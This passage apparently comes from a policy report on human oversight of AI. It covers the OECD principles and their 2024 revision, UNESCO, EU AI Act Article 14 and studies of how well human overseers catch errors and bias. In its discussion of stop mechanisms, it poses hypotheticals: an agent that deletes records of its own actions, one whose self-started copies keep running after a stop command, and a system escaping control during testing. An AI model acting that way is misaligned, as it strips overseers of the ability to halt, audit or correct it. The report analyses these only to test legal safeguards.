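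The OECD may well have taken the phrase from these guidelines. The Public Voice is a project of the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), whose president, Marc Rotenberg, belonged to the OECD's expert group. In November 2018, while the group was still meeting, Rotenberg urged OECD countries to endorse the guidelines (EPIC, 2018). CSISAC's *AI Artificial Intelligence OECD Announces AI Principles* (2019) later credited the project with a "key role" in developing the OECD principles. But CSISAC represents civil society at the OECD, and Rotenberg was one of its delegates to the group, so it had an interest in claiming influence. In its own account of the drafting, the OECD does not attribute the phrase to anyone.

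If the drafters did borrow from the guidelines, they left out the part most relevant to loss of control. The last guideline, the "Termination Obligation", requires an institution to terminate its AI system if human control is no longer possible. This makes sense for partial losses of control, as when engineers can no longer correct a system's behaviour but can still cut the power to its servers. An institution that has lost all control cannot terminate anything.

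The 2019 OECD text states, in its definition of an AI system's lifecycle, that people may decide to retire a system at any point during its operation, but it does not require anyone to make sure that they can.

### The expert group and Asilomar

Between September 2018 and February 2019, the expert group met twice in Paris, once at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and once in Dubai. Most members came from governments. According to the OECD's list of participants, the others included Jack Clark of OpenAI, Verity Harding of DeepMind, Konstantinos Karachalios of IEEE and an official from UNESCO. According to the Berkman Klein Center (2019), two of whose staff took part, the OECD then reviewed the group's proposals and developed them into the final principles.

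Neither the Recommendation nor the OECD's summary of its drafting mentions Asilomar. The OECD knew of the Asilomar list, which its 2019 report *Artificial Intelligence in Society* describes among other guidelines from outside government. The Universal Guidelines also cite the list. The drafters could therefore have come across principle 16 in at least two ways, but neither is evidence that they used it.

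The closest parallel to principle 16 is in the OECD's 2019 definition of an AI system as a machine-based system that pursues "human-defined objectives". The Asilomar principle used a similar phrase, "human-chosen objectives", but as a demand rather than as part of a definition. Read literally, the OECD definition oddly excludes a machine that has started to pursue a goal no human defined, so the OECD principles would not apply to it.

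In November 2023, governments removed the phrase "human-defined objectives" from the OECD's definition of an AI system. The new definition covers systems with "explicit or implicit objectives" and recognises that some systems adapt after deployment. The OECD gave technical accuracy as the reason and did not mention control. Still, the change made clear that the principles cover systems whose goals nobody wrote down, and any rule about losing control of such systems would need that coverage.

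The 2019 wording also spread beyond the OECD that June, when the leaders of the G20, which includes China, India and Russia, met in Osaka and welcomed a set of G20 AI Principles drawn from the Recommendation. Informa Connect noted that the G20 statement linked human-centred AI to the protection of privacy and personal data, so the emphasis was again on protecting individuals. The G20 principles are a separate text, so later OECD revisions do not automatically change them.

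### The revision of May 2024

OECD's *Revised Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) changed principles 1.2 and 1.4 as follows:

| Clause | 2019 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, heading | Human-centred values and fairness | "Respect for the rule of law, human rights and democratic values", with fairness and privacy named as part of these |
| 1.2(a), values | Begins with "freedom, dignity and autonomy" | Begins with non-discrimination and equality; "autonomy" becomes "autonomy of individuals"; adds misinformation and disinformation |
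| 1.2(b), safeguards | "capacity for human determination" | "capacity for human agency and oversight", including against misuse and uses outside the intended purpose |
| 1.4(a), safety | No unreasonable safety risk | No unreasonable safety or security risks |
| 1.4(b) | Traceability of data and decisions (now in 1.5) | Mechanisms to override, repair or decommission systems |
| 1.4(c) | Risk management (now in 1.5) | Mechanisms to support the integrity of information |

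*The 2024 update to the OECD AI Principles* (Giardini and Fritz, 2024) counts the clause on overriding and decommissioning as one of three new provisions, and the switch to "human agency and oversight" as an amendment to an existing one.

The revised text adds the words "of individuals", which tie autonomy to the individual. Readers of the 2019 text could take autonomy to include a community's power to govern itself, as the European ethics group had in 2018.

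In a report to ministers on the Recommendation's first five years, the OECD (2024) explained the changes. It warned that people can repurpose adaptable AI systems for tasks their designers never intended. Some do so deliberately, for example to carry out cyber-attacks, and others misuse systems by mistake. The OECD therefore proposed a capacity for human agency and oversight throughout a system's lifecycle.

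This explains why the OECD added misuse but not why it dropped "human determination". One plausible reason is consistency with the EU, whose experts had used "human agency and oversight" as a heading in 2019. The report cited the EU's proposed AI Act when it recommended adding privacy to the heading of principle 1.2, so its drafters were paying attention to European wording. The old phrase may also have had little effect. The report listed what governments had done under principle 1.2, including impact assessments, privacy guidance, quality labels and work on bias, but none of its examples was a mechanism for human determination.

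"Human agency and oversight" is weaker than "human determination" for individual decisions. In ordinary English, determining a student's mark means deciding what it is, but a person can oversee marking by only watching a program do it. The practical loss may be small, since the OECD had already reduced "determination" to a human in the loop.

Human oversight of misuse is also a different task from supervising a machine, because it involves people overseeing other people. If a fraudster uses a voice-cloning service to impersonate people's relatives, staff at the company that runs the service could notice the pattern and close the account. They cannot do this if the fraudster has downloaded the model and runs it at home.

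### The clause on overriding and decommissioning

Under the new clause in principle 1.4, mechanisms should ensure that people can override, repair or safely decommission AI systems that "risk causing undue harm or exhibit undesired behaviour". The report to ministers proposed the clause in light of discussions on the "potential risk of humans losing control over AI systems", a main topic at the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted in November 2023.

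This is much better evidence of concern about control than a resemblance between two phrases. It conflicts, however, with a post on the OECD's website, *Evolving with innovation* (2024), which states that the principles address tangible risks such as privacy violations "rather than hypothetical scenarios". The post carries a disclaimer that the views are its authors' own, so the report is the better guide to why the clause exists. The authors may also have seen stopping a faulty system as the ordinary precaution it is.

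Stuart Russell, who spoke at Asilomar, co-chaired the OECD's new expert group on AI futures, according to an OECD (2023) summary of a meeting on generative AI. He could have brought the concern with him, but the report attributes the clause to the summit discussions.

The placement of the two clauses matters because they address different sources of danger. Principle 1.2 concerns people's rights, and its safeguards protect people from decisions and, since 2024, from other people's misuse. Principle 1.4 concerns the safety of the system itself. For example, a visa program that refuses everyone from one country may be working exactly as its designers intended, but applicants still need protection from its decisions under principle 1.2. If an AI agent in a laboratory deletes the records of its own actions, it may not have violated anyone's rights, so principle 1.2 offers little help, but principle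 1.4 applies because the behaviour is clearly undesired.

The two clauses overlap, because the visa program also risks causing undue harm. But only the clause in 1.4 covers worrying behaviour that has not yet hurt anyone.

Overriding, repairing and decommissioning a system correspond closely to directing, correcting and stopping it, the three abilities people lose when they lose control. The clause therefore restores much of the concern about losing control, and it goes further than Asilomar principle 22 because it covers all AI systems. Some readings of principle 16 allow a government to hand over a decision irrevocably, which would be hard to reconcile with the clause.

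The clause does not restore the choice of whether to delegate. The examination board could hand all its marking to the program without consulting anyone, as long as it could stop the program later.

The protection the clause gives depends on several assumptions, including that somebody controls every copy of a system people might need to stop. A developer that has published a model for anyone to download can remove it from its website but cannot decommission the copies. Read strictly, the clause would count against publishing any model that might turn out to be dangerous. Governments probably did not intend this, since the same revision encourages investment in open-source tools. They also added the qualifier "as appropriate", which was not in the report's proposal.

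Another assumption is that the mechanism still works when the system misbehaves. This is reasonable for a marking program that gives strange grades, because that fault does not affect the off switch. But when an agent avoids being shut down, the undesired behaviour itself stops the mechanism from working. The clause calls for mechanisms that "ensure" people can override a system, so on a strict reading nobody should run an agent unless they can stop it even when it resists. On a looser reading, a switch that worked in testing is enough. The text does not settle which reading is correct, and the choice matters most for the most capable systems.

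The clause also does not state who or what should override an AI system. In its summary of the revision, the OECD wrote that systems should be decommissioned safely "by human interaction", but those words are not in the clause. An automatic circuit breaker that halts a trading program would satisfy the clause and act faster than any person. If the circuit breaker were an AI system, people would depend on one AI system to control another.

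Finally, the people who stop a system have to be able to manage without it. Governments also added the word "safely" to the report's proposal. Switching off the software that balances an electric grid is safe only if engineers have another way to balance it. A strict reading of "safely" would require operators to keep such alternatives, which would guard against the slow loss of skills that left the benefits office unable to work without its program.

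The Recommendation has no inspectors to enforce any of these readings. The OECD describes a toolkit that includes a self-assessment tool, but countries use it to evaluate their own alignment with the principles. The next report to the OECD's council on how governments have carried out the principles is due by May 2029.

### UNESCO's version

UNESCO (2021) adopted its Recommendation on the ethics of AI in November 2021, between the two OECD texts, and combined both ideas in one principle, "human oversight and determination". Under this principle, people may sometimes rely on AI because it works well, but the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains with humans. As a rule, they should not cede life and death decisions to AI.

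This wording is closer to Asilomar than either OECD version because it treats handing over control as a choice people make. "Cede control" also makes it clearer than "delegate" does that people give something up. The restriction to "limited contexts" is stricter than anything in principle 16, although a handover in a narrow context could still be permanent.

The rule on life and death would keep a program from deciding which patient gets the last intensive care bed. It cannot be absolute, because a car that automatically brakes for a child makes a life and death decision faster than any person could, and few people would want it to wait for one. The words "as a rule" allow this exception but do not specify who may decide on others.

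## Human oversight as a legal duty: Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Ten months after the expert guidelines appeared, the European Commission proposed turning their requirement on human oversight into law, as one of several mandatory requirements for high-risk AI. Its *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) noted that many sectors had no specific rules on oversight. A formal proposal followed in April 2021, and the AI Act in June 2024.

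### From the White Paper to the Act

The White Paper gave four examples of what oversight could mean:

- A program may propose to refuse someone social security benefits, but only a human may take that decision.
- A program may refuse a credit card immediately, but a human must be able to review the refusal afterwards.
- A driverless car has a stop button or procedure for when a person judges that the car is not operating safely.
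- The designers make the car stop operating when poor visibility could make its sensors unreliable.

The 2021 proposal replaced these examples with a list of things that the supervising person must be able to do. The list can apply to any high-risk system, but it leaves out the rule about benefits, and with it the idea that only people should make some decisions. The EESC later recommended that the law reserve certain decisions for humans, but Article 14 does so only in one rule on biometric identification.

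Parliament and the Council then made several changes, including a new chapter on general-purpose AI models, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). Their changes to the rules on oversight were smaller:

| Subject | Proposal, 2021 | Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| How strict oversight must be | "As appropriate to the circumstances" | In proportion to the risks, the system's level of autonomy and the context of use |
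| Understanding | Overseers "fully understand" the system's capacities and limitations | Overseers "properly understand" the relevant ones |
| Stopping | A stop button or similar procedure | The procedure must also bring the system to a halt in a safe state |
| Remote biometric identification | Two people confirm a match before anyone acts on it | They do so separately, and need competence, training and authority; exceptions for police, migration, border and asylum work |
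| Staff | No duty to assign competent overseers | Article 26 creates this duty |

Replacing "fully" with "properly" weakened the requirement but made it more realistic. Nobody knows all the capacities and limitations of a large neural network, so the proposal, read literally, would have kept many useful systems off the market.

The expert group's 2018 draft required stricter governance for more autonomous machines. The final guidelines dropped this rule, but Article 14's reference to autonomy revived it. Under the Act, a very autonomous system needs stronger oversight measures even if its operator already employs a skilled team.

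### The five paragraphs

The European Commission's online version of *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, marks no changes from the Digital Omnibus. Most of the article's duties fall on the provider, the company that develops an AI system and puts it on the market.

Paragraph 1 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can "effectively" oversee them during use. A provider therefore may not sell a system for a high-risk use if nobody can oversee it, a limit that the expert guidelines lacked.

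How firm this limit is depends on how "effectively" is interpreted. Software that balances an electric grid may act too fast for anyone to step in. The table of contents of DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), the German edition of a draft European standard on oversight, lists a clause on the "technical infeasibility of real-time human intervention". This suggests that some such systems are expected to comply by other means.

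Under paragraph 2, oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, especially risks that remain after the provider has met the Act's other requirements. The paragraph does not mention loss of control, so a system that nobody can stop is a concern under Article 14 only if it might harm people in one of these three ways, though this probably includes most of the cases people worry about.

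Under paragraph 3, providers can build oversight measures into the system where this is technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), explains the article with the example of a smart insulin pump. The manufacturer could build a screen on which a doctor has to approve each dose, and leave the training of doctors to the hospital.

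Under this division, a manufacturer could be tempted to leave the difficult part to its customers. The draft standard seems to address this, because DIN lists clauses on the conditions for measures that deployers carry out and on limits to the remaining risk.

Under paragraph 4, the provider must supply the system in such a way that the people overseeing it are able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

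- (a) understand its relevant capacities and limitations, and monitor it well enough to detect and deal with anomalies, malfunctions and unexpected performance;
- (b) remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output;
- (c) interpret its output correctly;
- (d) decide not to use it in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- (e) intervene in its operation, or interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

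Point (b) requires little, since a person can know about automation bias and still approve whatever the program proposes. AESIA suggests a more demanding measure, a "forced error" mode in which the system is set to give some wrong outputs during testing or training. For example, the insulin pump might be set to propose an unsuitable dose to test whether the doctor notices. The agency would allow this mode only in test environments, because in normal operation it could cause the error it is meant to prevent.

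Paragraph 5 covers remote biometric identification, in which software recognises people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement. If cameras at a football stadium match a spectator's face to a list of banned fans, two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must separately confirm the match before staff turn the spectator away. This is the only rule in Article 14 that requires human approval before anyone acts on a system's output.

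National or EU lawmakers can lift the two-person rule for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate there. The exception allows a weaker check where mistakes do more harm, since a false match by the police can lead to an arrest, while one at a stadium might only spoil a fan's evening. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, includes another article that limits this harm by forbidding police who identify people from recordings to take a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on the software's output.

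### A program that screens job applicants

Suppose a software company sells a program that scores job applications. A supermarket chain buys it and receives 4,000 applications for 100 jobs. The program recommends interviewing 400 applicants and rejecting the other 3,600. The chain assigns Marta, an experienced recruiter, to oversee the program.

Annex III of the Act lists recruitment as a high-risk use. The chain cannot avoid this classification by having Marta click to confirm each rejection. The law firm Arthur Cox notes that under the Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not affect whether a system is high-risk. This approach avoids the rubber-stamp problem of Article 22 of the GDPR.

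Once the rules apply, the two companies will have to do the following:

| Stage | Software company (provider) | Supermarket chain (deployer) |
|---|---|---|
| Before sale | Design the program so that people can understand, overrule and halt it; specify any oversight measures for the buyer | No oversight duty yet |
| Before first use | No new oversight duty | Assign competent overseers; inform workers' representatives and affected workers |
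| In use | Correct, withdraw, disable or recall the program if it breaks the rules | Monitor it, tell applicants about it, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend its use if it seems to present a risk |

The chain's main duty, under Article 26, is to assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training and authority, "as well as the necessary support". Marta meets this standard only if she knows how the program works and may overrule it. If she has ten seconds for each rejection, she arguably lacks the necessary support, although Article 26 does not mention time.

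Article 26 also leaves the chain free to organise its own staff and does not specify how many rejections Marta should read. At three minutes each, reading all 3,600 would take her 180 hours, or four and a half working weeks, while a random 5% sample would take nine hours.

In its non-binding guide, AESIA recommends that a person usually validate each action in high-risk cases, even when there are many. It does not particularly recommend letting the system act first and reversing mistakes later, because the effects on people's rights may be hard to undo. This advice goes further than Article 14.

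Suppose the program marks down anyone with a career gap, which hurts parents who stayed home with small children. If a tenth of the rejected applicants have such a gap, Marta's sample of 180 should include about 18 of them. She might well notice the pattern and could then overrule the scores for everyone affected.

Her discovery would trigger other duties. If the chain has reason to think that the program presents a risk, it must suspend use of the program and inform the software company and the national authority. The software company must investigate, and if the program breaks the rules, it must correct the program or take it out of service. If the company does not, the authority can have the program withdrawn from the market. These duties are probably more important than the stop button, because Marta can stop only her employer's copy.

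The rejected applicants have no rights under Article 14. Another article of the Act entitles them to an explanation of the program's role and the main elements of the decision, if the decision affects them significantly. To have a person reconsider their case, they still have to rely on Article 22 of the GDPR. The GDPR's preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example of a decision that Article 22 covers.

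The chain could also ask a general chatbot to rank the applications instead of using the specialised program. If the chatbot's provider has clearly excluded recruitment, the chain changes the system's intended purpose and becomes the provider of a high-risk system. It would then have to meet the design duties in Article 14 for a product it did not build, which it could hardly do without the original developer's help.

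### Deciding not to use the system

Point (d) of paragraph 4 lets Marta choose whether to delegate, because she must be able to decide, "in any particular situation", not to use the program. For example, she could set it aside for applicants who disclose a disability and read those applications herself.

Under Article 14(4)(d), the people overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to decide "in any particular situation" not to use it. The EU expert group's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI used the same phrase to define human-in-command. Under Asilomar principle 16, humans should choose "how and whether" to delegate decisions to AI systems. Point (d) is the part of the Act that best preserves the "whether", and it requires providers to make that choice possible.

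The choice belongs to the overseer, though, and the applicants and the public have no say in it. Even Marta's choice depends on her employer. The software company can give her a button for ignoring the scores, but it cannot stop the chain from telling her never to press it. On a natural reading, such an instruction would conflict with the chain's duty to give her the "necessary authority".

Point (d) also applies only after the chain has bought the program. Article 14 does not require the managers to ask whether software should screen applicants at all. A public hospital that bought the same program would come closer to having to ask this. Article 27 requires public bodies, private providers of public services and some financial companies to assess the likely effects on fundamental rights before they first use such a program. The hospital would have to describe who could be harmed, how people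 will oversee the program, and what it will do if the harm occurs. It must send the results to the authority, but Article 27 does not require it to give up the program if the results are bad.

The legislators made a few of these choices themselves. Article 5 of the Act forbids, for example, using AI to predict whether a person will commit a crime based solely on a profile of that person. Police may not delegate that judgment to a machine, however good their oversight of it. The European ethics group wanted this kind of collective choice in 2018, but Article 5 covers only a short list of uses.

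Over time, Marta could lose her choice in practice, even if no one formally takes it away. If the chain lets its other recruiters go because the program works well, she will be left with 4,000 applications, more than she can read alone. The program would still comply with Article 14, because the provider's duty concerns how the program is built and supplied. The chain's duty to provide "necessary support" might require it to keep some recruiters, though only on a generous reading.

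### A stop button for systems that stop

The stop procedure in point (e) suits the screening program well because a fault in how the program scores people does not affect the stop button, and the applications can wait after a halt.

Other systems are harder to stop safely. A patient may be in danger if an insulin pump switches off and nothing replaces it. This is why the legislators added the words about a "safe state" to the 2021 proposal. AESIA recommends a mechanism for immediate deactivation and mentions continuity plans to restore the process the system supported.

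Point (e) is written for a system that halts when someone tells it to. Suppose an employer uses an AI agent that recruits staff over several weeks, writes its own programs and can start copies of itself on other computers. A manager presses stop and the original halts, but two copies keep running. The agent has the stop button that point (e) requires, but the manager has no control over the copies.

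There is a good argument that such an agent is illegal anyway. Paragraph 1 requires that people can oversee it "effectively", and they cannot do so if it keeps running after they try to stop it. On this reading, a provider would have to show that the agent stops even when stopping conflicts with its task.

But the provider has to establish compliance before sale, and an agent that stops in every test might not stop in use. There is little sign that the draft standard addresses this. DIN lists clauses on how overseers disregard, override and reverse an output and bring a system to a safe state, but none of the headings concerns a system that resists. The EU deals with this risk mainly through its separate duties for general-purpose models.

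### Which systems, uses and periods the article covers

Article 14 applies only to high-risk systems, which include certain products and uses in areas such as employment, education, credit and policing. AI research is not among them, so Article 14 does not require human oversight of a system that runs an AI company's research. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover the weapons that led to the debate on meaningful human control.

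General-purpose assistants could still fall under Article 14. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system that its provider presents as broadly useful counts as high-risk unless the provider consistently excludes high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. If the final guidelines keep this interpretation, Article 14 will cover more of the highly capable systems than the Act's list of high-risk uses suggests.

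Oversight also need only address risks from a system's intended purpose or from misuse that the provider could reasonably foresee. A careful provider would expect that the chain might use the applicants' scores a year later to decide whom to dismiss. A thief using the program to find lonely people to defraud is harder to foresee. This limit concerns how people use a system. Screening applicants is the program's intended purpose, so if it behaves strangely while doing that, Marta must be able to detect the problem.

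The last limit is that Article 14 requires oversight only while a system is in use. The Act does not apply to research, testing and development before a system reaches the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. This makes sense for a screening program, which cannot reject anyone while it is still in the laboratory. It is much less reassuring for a system that might escape its developers' control during testing, because that could happen before anyone sells it or puts it into service.

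### The position in December 2026

Under the Digital Omnibus, Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in Annex III, including recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products, such as the insulin pump. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* also allows the Commission to limit the article for some products if other EU law protects people at least as well. AI in machinery will no longer fall directly under Article 14. Instead, the European Union requires the Commission to write corresponding requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028.

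Until then, companies need to work out what "effectively" means in practice, and most of the guidance is still in draft. The most important guidance will be a harmonised standard, a technical document that companies can follow to be legally presumed compliant. For oversight, this was supposed to be prEN 18229-1. ISS, Serbia's standards institute, earlier described it as covering logging, transparency and human oversight together.

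The drafters have since split up the draft standard. In March 2026, ISS (2026) registered a new project, prEN 18229-3, for transparency and human oversight. By May, the draft of Part 1 covered only logging, as the title page of CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) shows. Part 3 came out in Germany on 7 August as a draft on human oversight that can still change, and DIN accepted public comments on it until 7 October.

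The draft gives some idea of what companies will have to do. It covers the time within which an overseer must react, tests for automation bias, and three categories of measures: retrospective review, intervention after an alert, and continuous monitoring. All three start once the system is running, so none corresponds to human-in-command, which included deciding whether to use a system.

A separate international draft, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), offers guidance on human oversight in general. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) predicted that both Article 14 and wider international thinking on governing human oversight would shape part of this work.

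Standards bodies will largely decide how strict Article 14 is, and outsiders find it hard to follow their work. On 27 November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of the AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

The Commission's guidance is also late. In January 2026, it planned to explain both the classification of high-risk systems and the requirements for them within the year, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines for implementing the AI Act* (2026). It missed a February deadline for the part on classification and released a draft on 19 May, Duball reported in *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. Companies and others could comment until 23 June. The draft is not binding and covers only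 classification, leaving the requirements, including oversight, to later guidelines.

For now, AESIA's guide is one of the few official documents that go through Article 14 point by point. It dates from December 2025, before the Omnibus, and the agency promised to update it once the amendments passed. It also refers readers to the draft standard prEN 18229-1 for human oversight, but that draft no longer covers the topic.

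Some high-risk systems may never have to comply. The Act will apply to a system already on the market before the new dates only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The European Union clarified that a single unit on the market before those dates is enough to qualify for this exemption. If the software company lawfully sells one copy of its screening program before 2 December 2027, it can keep selling the same design to private employers for years without meeting Article 14.

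## Whether human overseers catch errors and unfair decisions

Even a hiring program that complies fully with Article 14 protects job applicants only if the recruiter who oversees it does what the law expects. The recruiter has to notice that a rejection is wrong, judge the applicant better than the program did, and be free to overrule it.

### What governments expect of overseers

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that tell officials how to oversee algorithms. They take three approaches:

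- Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, as Article 22 of the GDPR does.
- Fourteen stress discretion, meaning that officials may depart from the program's advice.
- Seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. The overseer should be able to override the program, understand it, and weigh all the relevant information. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act is one of these.

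Green concluded that people cannot reliably do what any of these policies require. Police in London judged matches from a face recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. American judges overrule risk scores, but frequently to detain defendants whose scores favored release, and they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Giving either group more discretion would not have helped, because the police deferred too much and the judges overruled scores in the wrong cases.

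Explaining how a program reached its result can make people trust it more, even when the result is wrong. People who don't defer to a program may still pay more attention to whatever it measures. For example, a judge who sees a risk score tends to give risk more weight when sentencing, often without realising it.

Green also objects that human oversight makes bad programs easier to adopt and gives their buyers someone to blame. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a face recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the investigators, and so did the police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The European ethics group had raised a similar concern in 2018, when it warned about people who serve as moral "crumple zones".

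### Why better machines can have worse supervisors

As Green recounts, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that organisations automate a task because the machine does it better, then ask the people who used to do it to check the machine, which she called "an impossible task".

People also get worse at overseeing machines over time. Even a motivated person cannot stay focused on a screen where almost nothing happens for much more than half an hour, and skills fade without practice. Above all, people who have repeatedly seen a machine succeed stop expecting it to fail, while they stay more alert with one that often goes wrong. A machine that is nearly always right is therefore the most dangerous kind, which is what worried John Havens in 2017.

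A more accurate program can lead to more uncorrected errors if its overseer becomes less alert. Suppose a program makes 10,000 decisions and gets 400 wrong. An alert overseer catches 300 of the errors, so 100 people suffer a wrong decision. The vendor then halves the error rate, so the program makes only 200 errors in the same number of decisions. But the overseer has relaxed and catches only 20 of them, so 180 people suffer a wrong decision.

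If the vendor eventually reduces the errors to ten, it hardly matters that the overseer catches none of them. A growing number of human-factors experts, who study how people work with machines, reluctantly accept this exception. They would let a machine take over high-stakes decisions only if it is significantly better at them than skilled people.

The exception is sensible when errors are spread evenly across applicants. It is less reassuring if all ten errors affect applicants from the same small minority, or if a faulty update brings back the 400 errors after the overseer has stopped checking.

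Organisations can also divide the work so that nobody has to watch the software. New Zealand's public accident insurer receives about two million claims a year and accepts roughly 96% of them. In 2018 it planned to let software accept simple claims, such as one for a cut that needed stitches, and pass the rest to staff. The software could not decline a claim, so no overseer had to catch wrongful refusals, and the staff still had real decisions to make.

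### Missing errors while checking for them

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) asked 36 people to oversee an AI agent that wrote short computer programs. Each person had six tasks. In two, the agent's code was correct, in two it visibly failed an automatic check, and in two it passed the check but contained a hidden defect. The participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

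In the first round, participants fixed the hidden defect in 10 of 36 tasks. After seeing their results, they fixed it in 18 of 35 tasks in the second round. In 34 of the 43 failures across both rounds, they rated their confidence in their work at four or five out of five.

Participants did some extra checking in 65 of the 71 tasks, so laziness does not explain this, but much of that checking could not have found the defect. In one task, the agent had to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Running the supplied example again did not reveal the error. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks, participants produced evidence of the defect and misread it. An inspector who counted how often Marta opens a file would therefore learn very little about her oversight.

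People seemed to become more alert after seeing the agent fail, but only briefly. They fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second group had only six people, so the evidence is weak, though it is consistent with the older research on complacency.

Real overseers might do better than this, because some participants said they tried less hard when little was at stake. They might also do worse, because far fewer than a third of a good program's tasks contain a hidden defect.

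Clearer displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) tested, with twelve people, a display that listed a task's requirements and the assumptions an agent had made while using the web. Participants found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy hardly changed (0.18 standard deviations). When they missed an error, they were more confident than before that the agent was right (0.85 standard deviations). Twelve people are too few for precise estimates, but the display did not clearly improve oversight.

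### Unfair decisions

Discrimination may be invisible in any single decision, whereas a good test can reveal whether a billing program gives the right answer. Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *No Thoughts Just AI*, with an experiment close to Marta's job. They had 528 people in the United States choose three of five candidates to interview, with four minutes to read the résumés. Four of the candidates were about equally qualified, of whom two were white and the other two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. A simulated AI system recommended some of the candidates.

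The results for high-status jobs, over the whole experiment, were as follows:

| The AI's advice | How often the AI favoured white candidates | How often people favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Balanced | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Always for white candidates | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased against white candidates | 26% | 25% |
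| Always against white candidates | 0% | 9% |

People treated the groups equally when they decided alone, but with a biased adviser they reproduced its bias almost exactly. Even those who thought the advice was poor often shifted their decisions towards it.

This result is limited because the candidates were equally qualified. The participants lost nothing by taking the AI's advice, and they might have resisted if it had passed over someone plainly better. But equal qualifications also make the experiment realistic in an important way, because any three of the four good candidates make a defensible shortlist. Marta could examine each shortlist carefully and never find a mistake. She would see the discrimination only by comparing hundreds of shortlists.

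*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment by the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional was shown 12 pairs of applicants for a job or a loan and chose one applicant from each pair. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed arithmetic or decided how much of a loan to repay, and the professionals earned more if they chose well.

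A third of the professionals worked without AI. Another third had advice from a "fair" program that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest had advice from one that used both and favoured men and Germans. The researchers told the last two groups which kind they had.

The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory program as the fair one. Without AI, they favoured women. This preference disappeared when they used the fair program, and they favoured men when they used the discriminatory one. The fair program did not reduce bias by nationality.

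However, even when the program rated one applicant much higher, these people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, and most would have earned more by always following the program. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that they showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) reports a similar pattern among cadets at the US Military Academy and members of the general public. In both groups, algorithm aversion occurred at a rate of about 45% and automation bias at less than 10%.

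Overseers can thus ignore a program's advice too often and still pass on its bias, because even a slight influence is enough if it is always in the same direction.

In interviews afterwards, professionals said they would put their company's interests before their own view of fairness. Only 13 people were interviewed, but their answers matter for the requirement that an overseer be free to act. The AI Act obliges Marta's employer to give her authority, but it cannot make her use it if she believes her managers like the program's choices.

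The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and corrected fewer of its errors when a correction took extra effort.

### When oversight helps

Human overseers help most when they have information the AI lacks. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) summarises a review of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI together did better than either alone on tasks where the people were better than the AI. Where the AI was better, adding a person usually made the results worse than those of the AI alone.

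In two medical studies, doctors using a language model did not outperform the model alone. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a trial with 50 doctors in which those who could consult a model scored 76% on diagnostic reasoning and those who could not scored 74%. The model alone scored 16 points more than the unaided doctors. *Physician clinical decision modification and bias assessment in a randomized controlled trial* reports that in a later study of treatment decisions, the model helped doctors, but they still did not outperform it.

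Professional experience offers some protection against automation bias. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found little or no such bias in studies where experts did tasks from their own work. The bias was clearer among online workers judging, for example, whether a stranger would commit another crime. Green acknowledges that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who had full discretion over which reports to investigate, overrode many of their program's errors.

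But even experts can follow wrong suggestions. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 82% to 46% among very experienced radiologists and from 80% to 20% among inexperienced ones.

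### Training, time and audits

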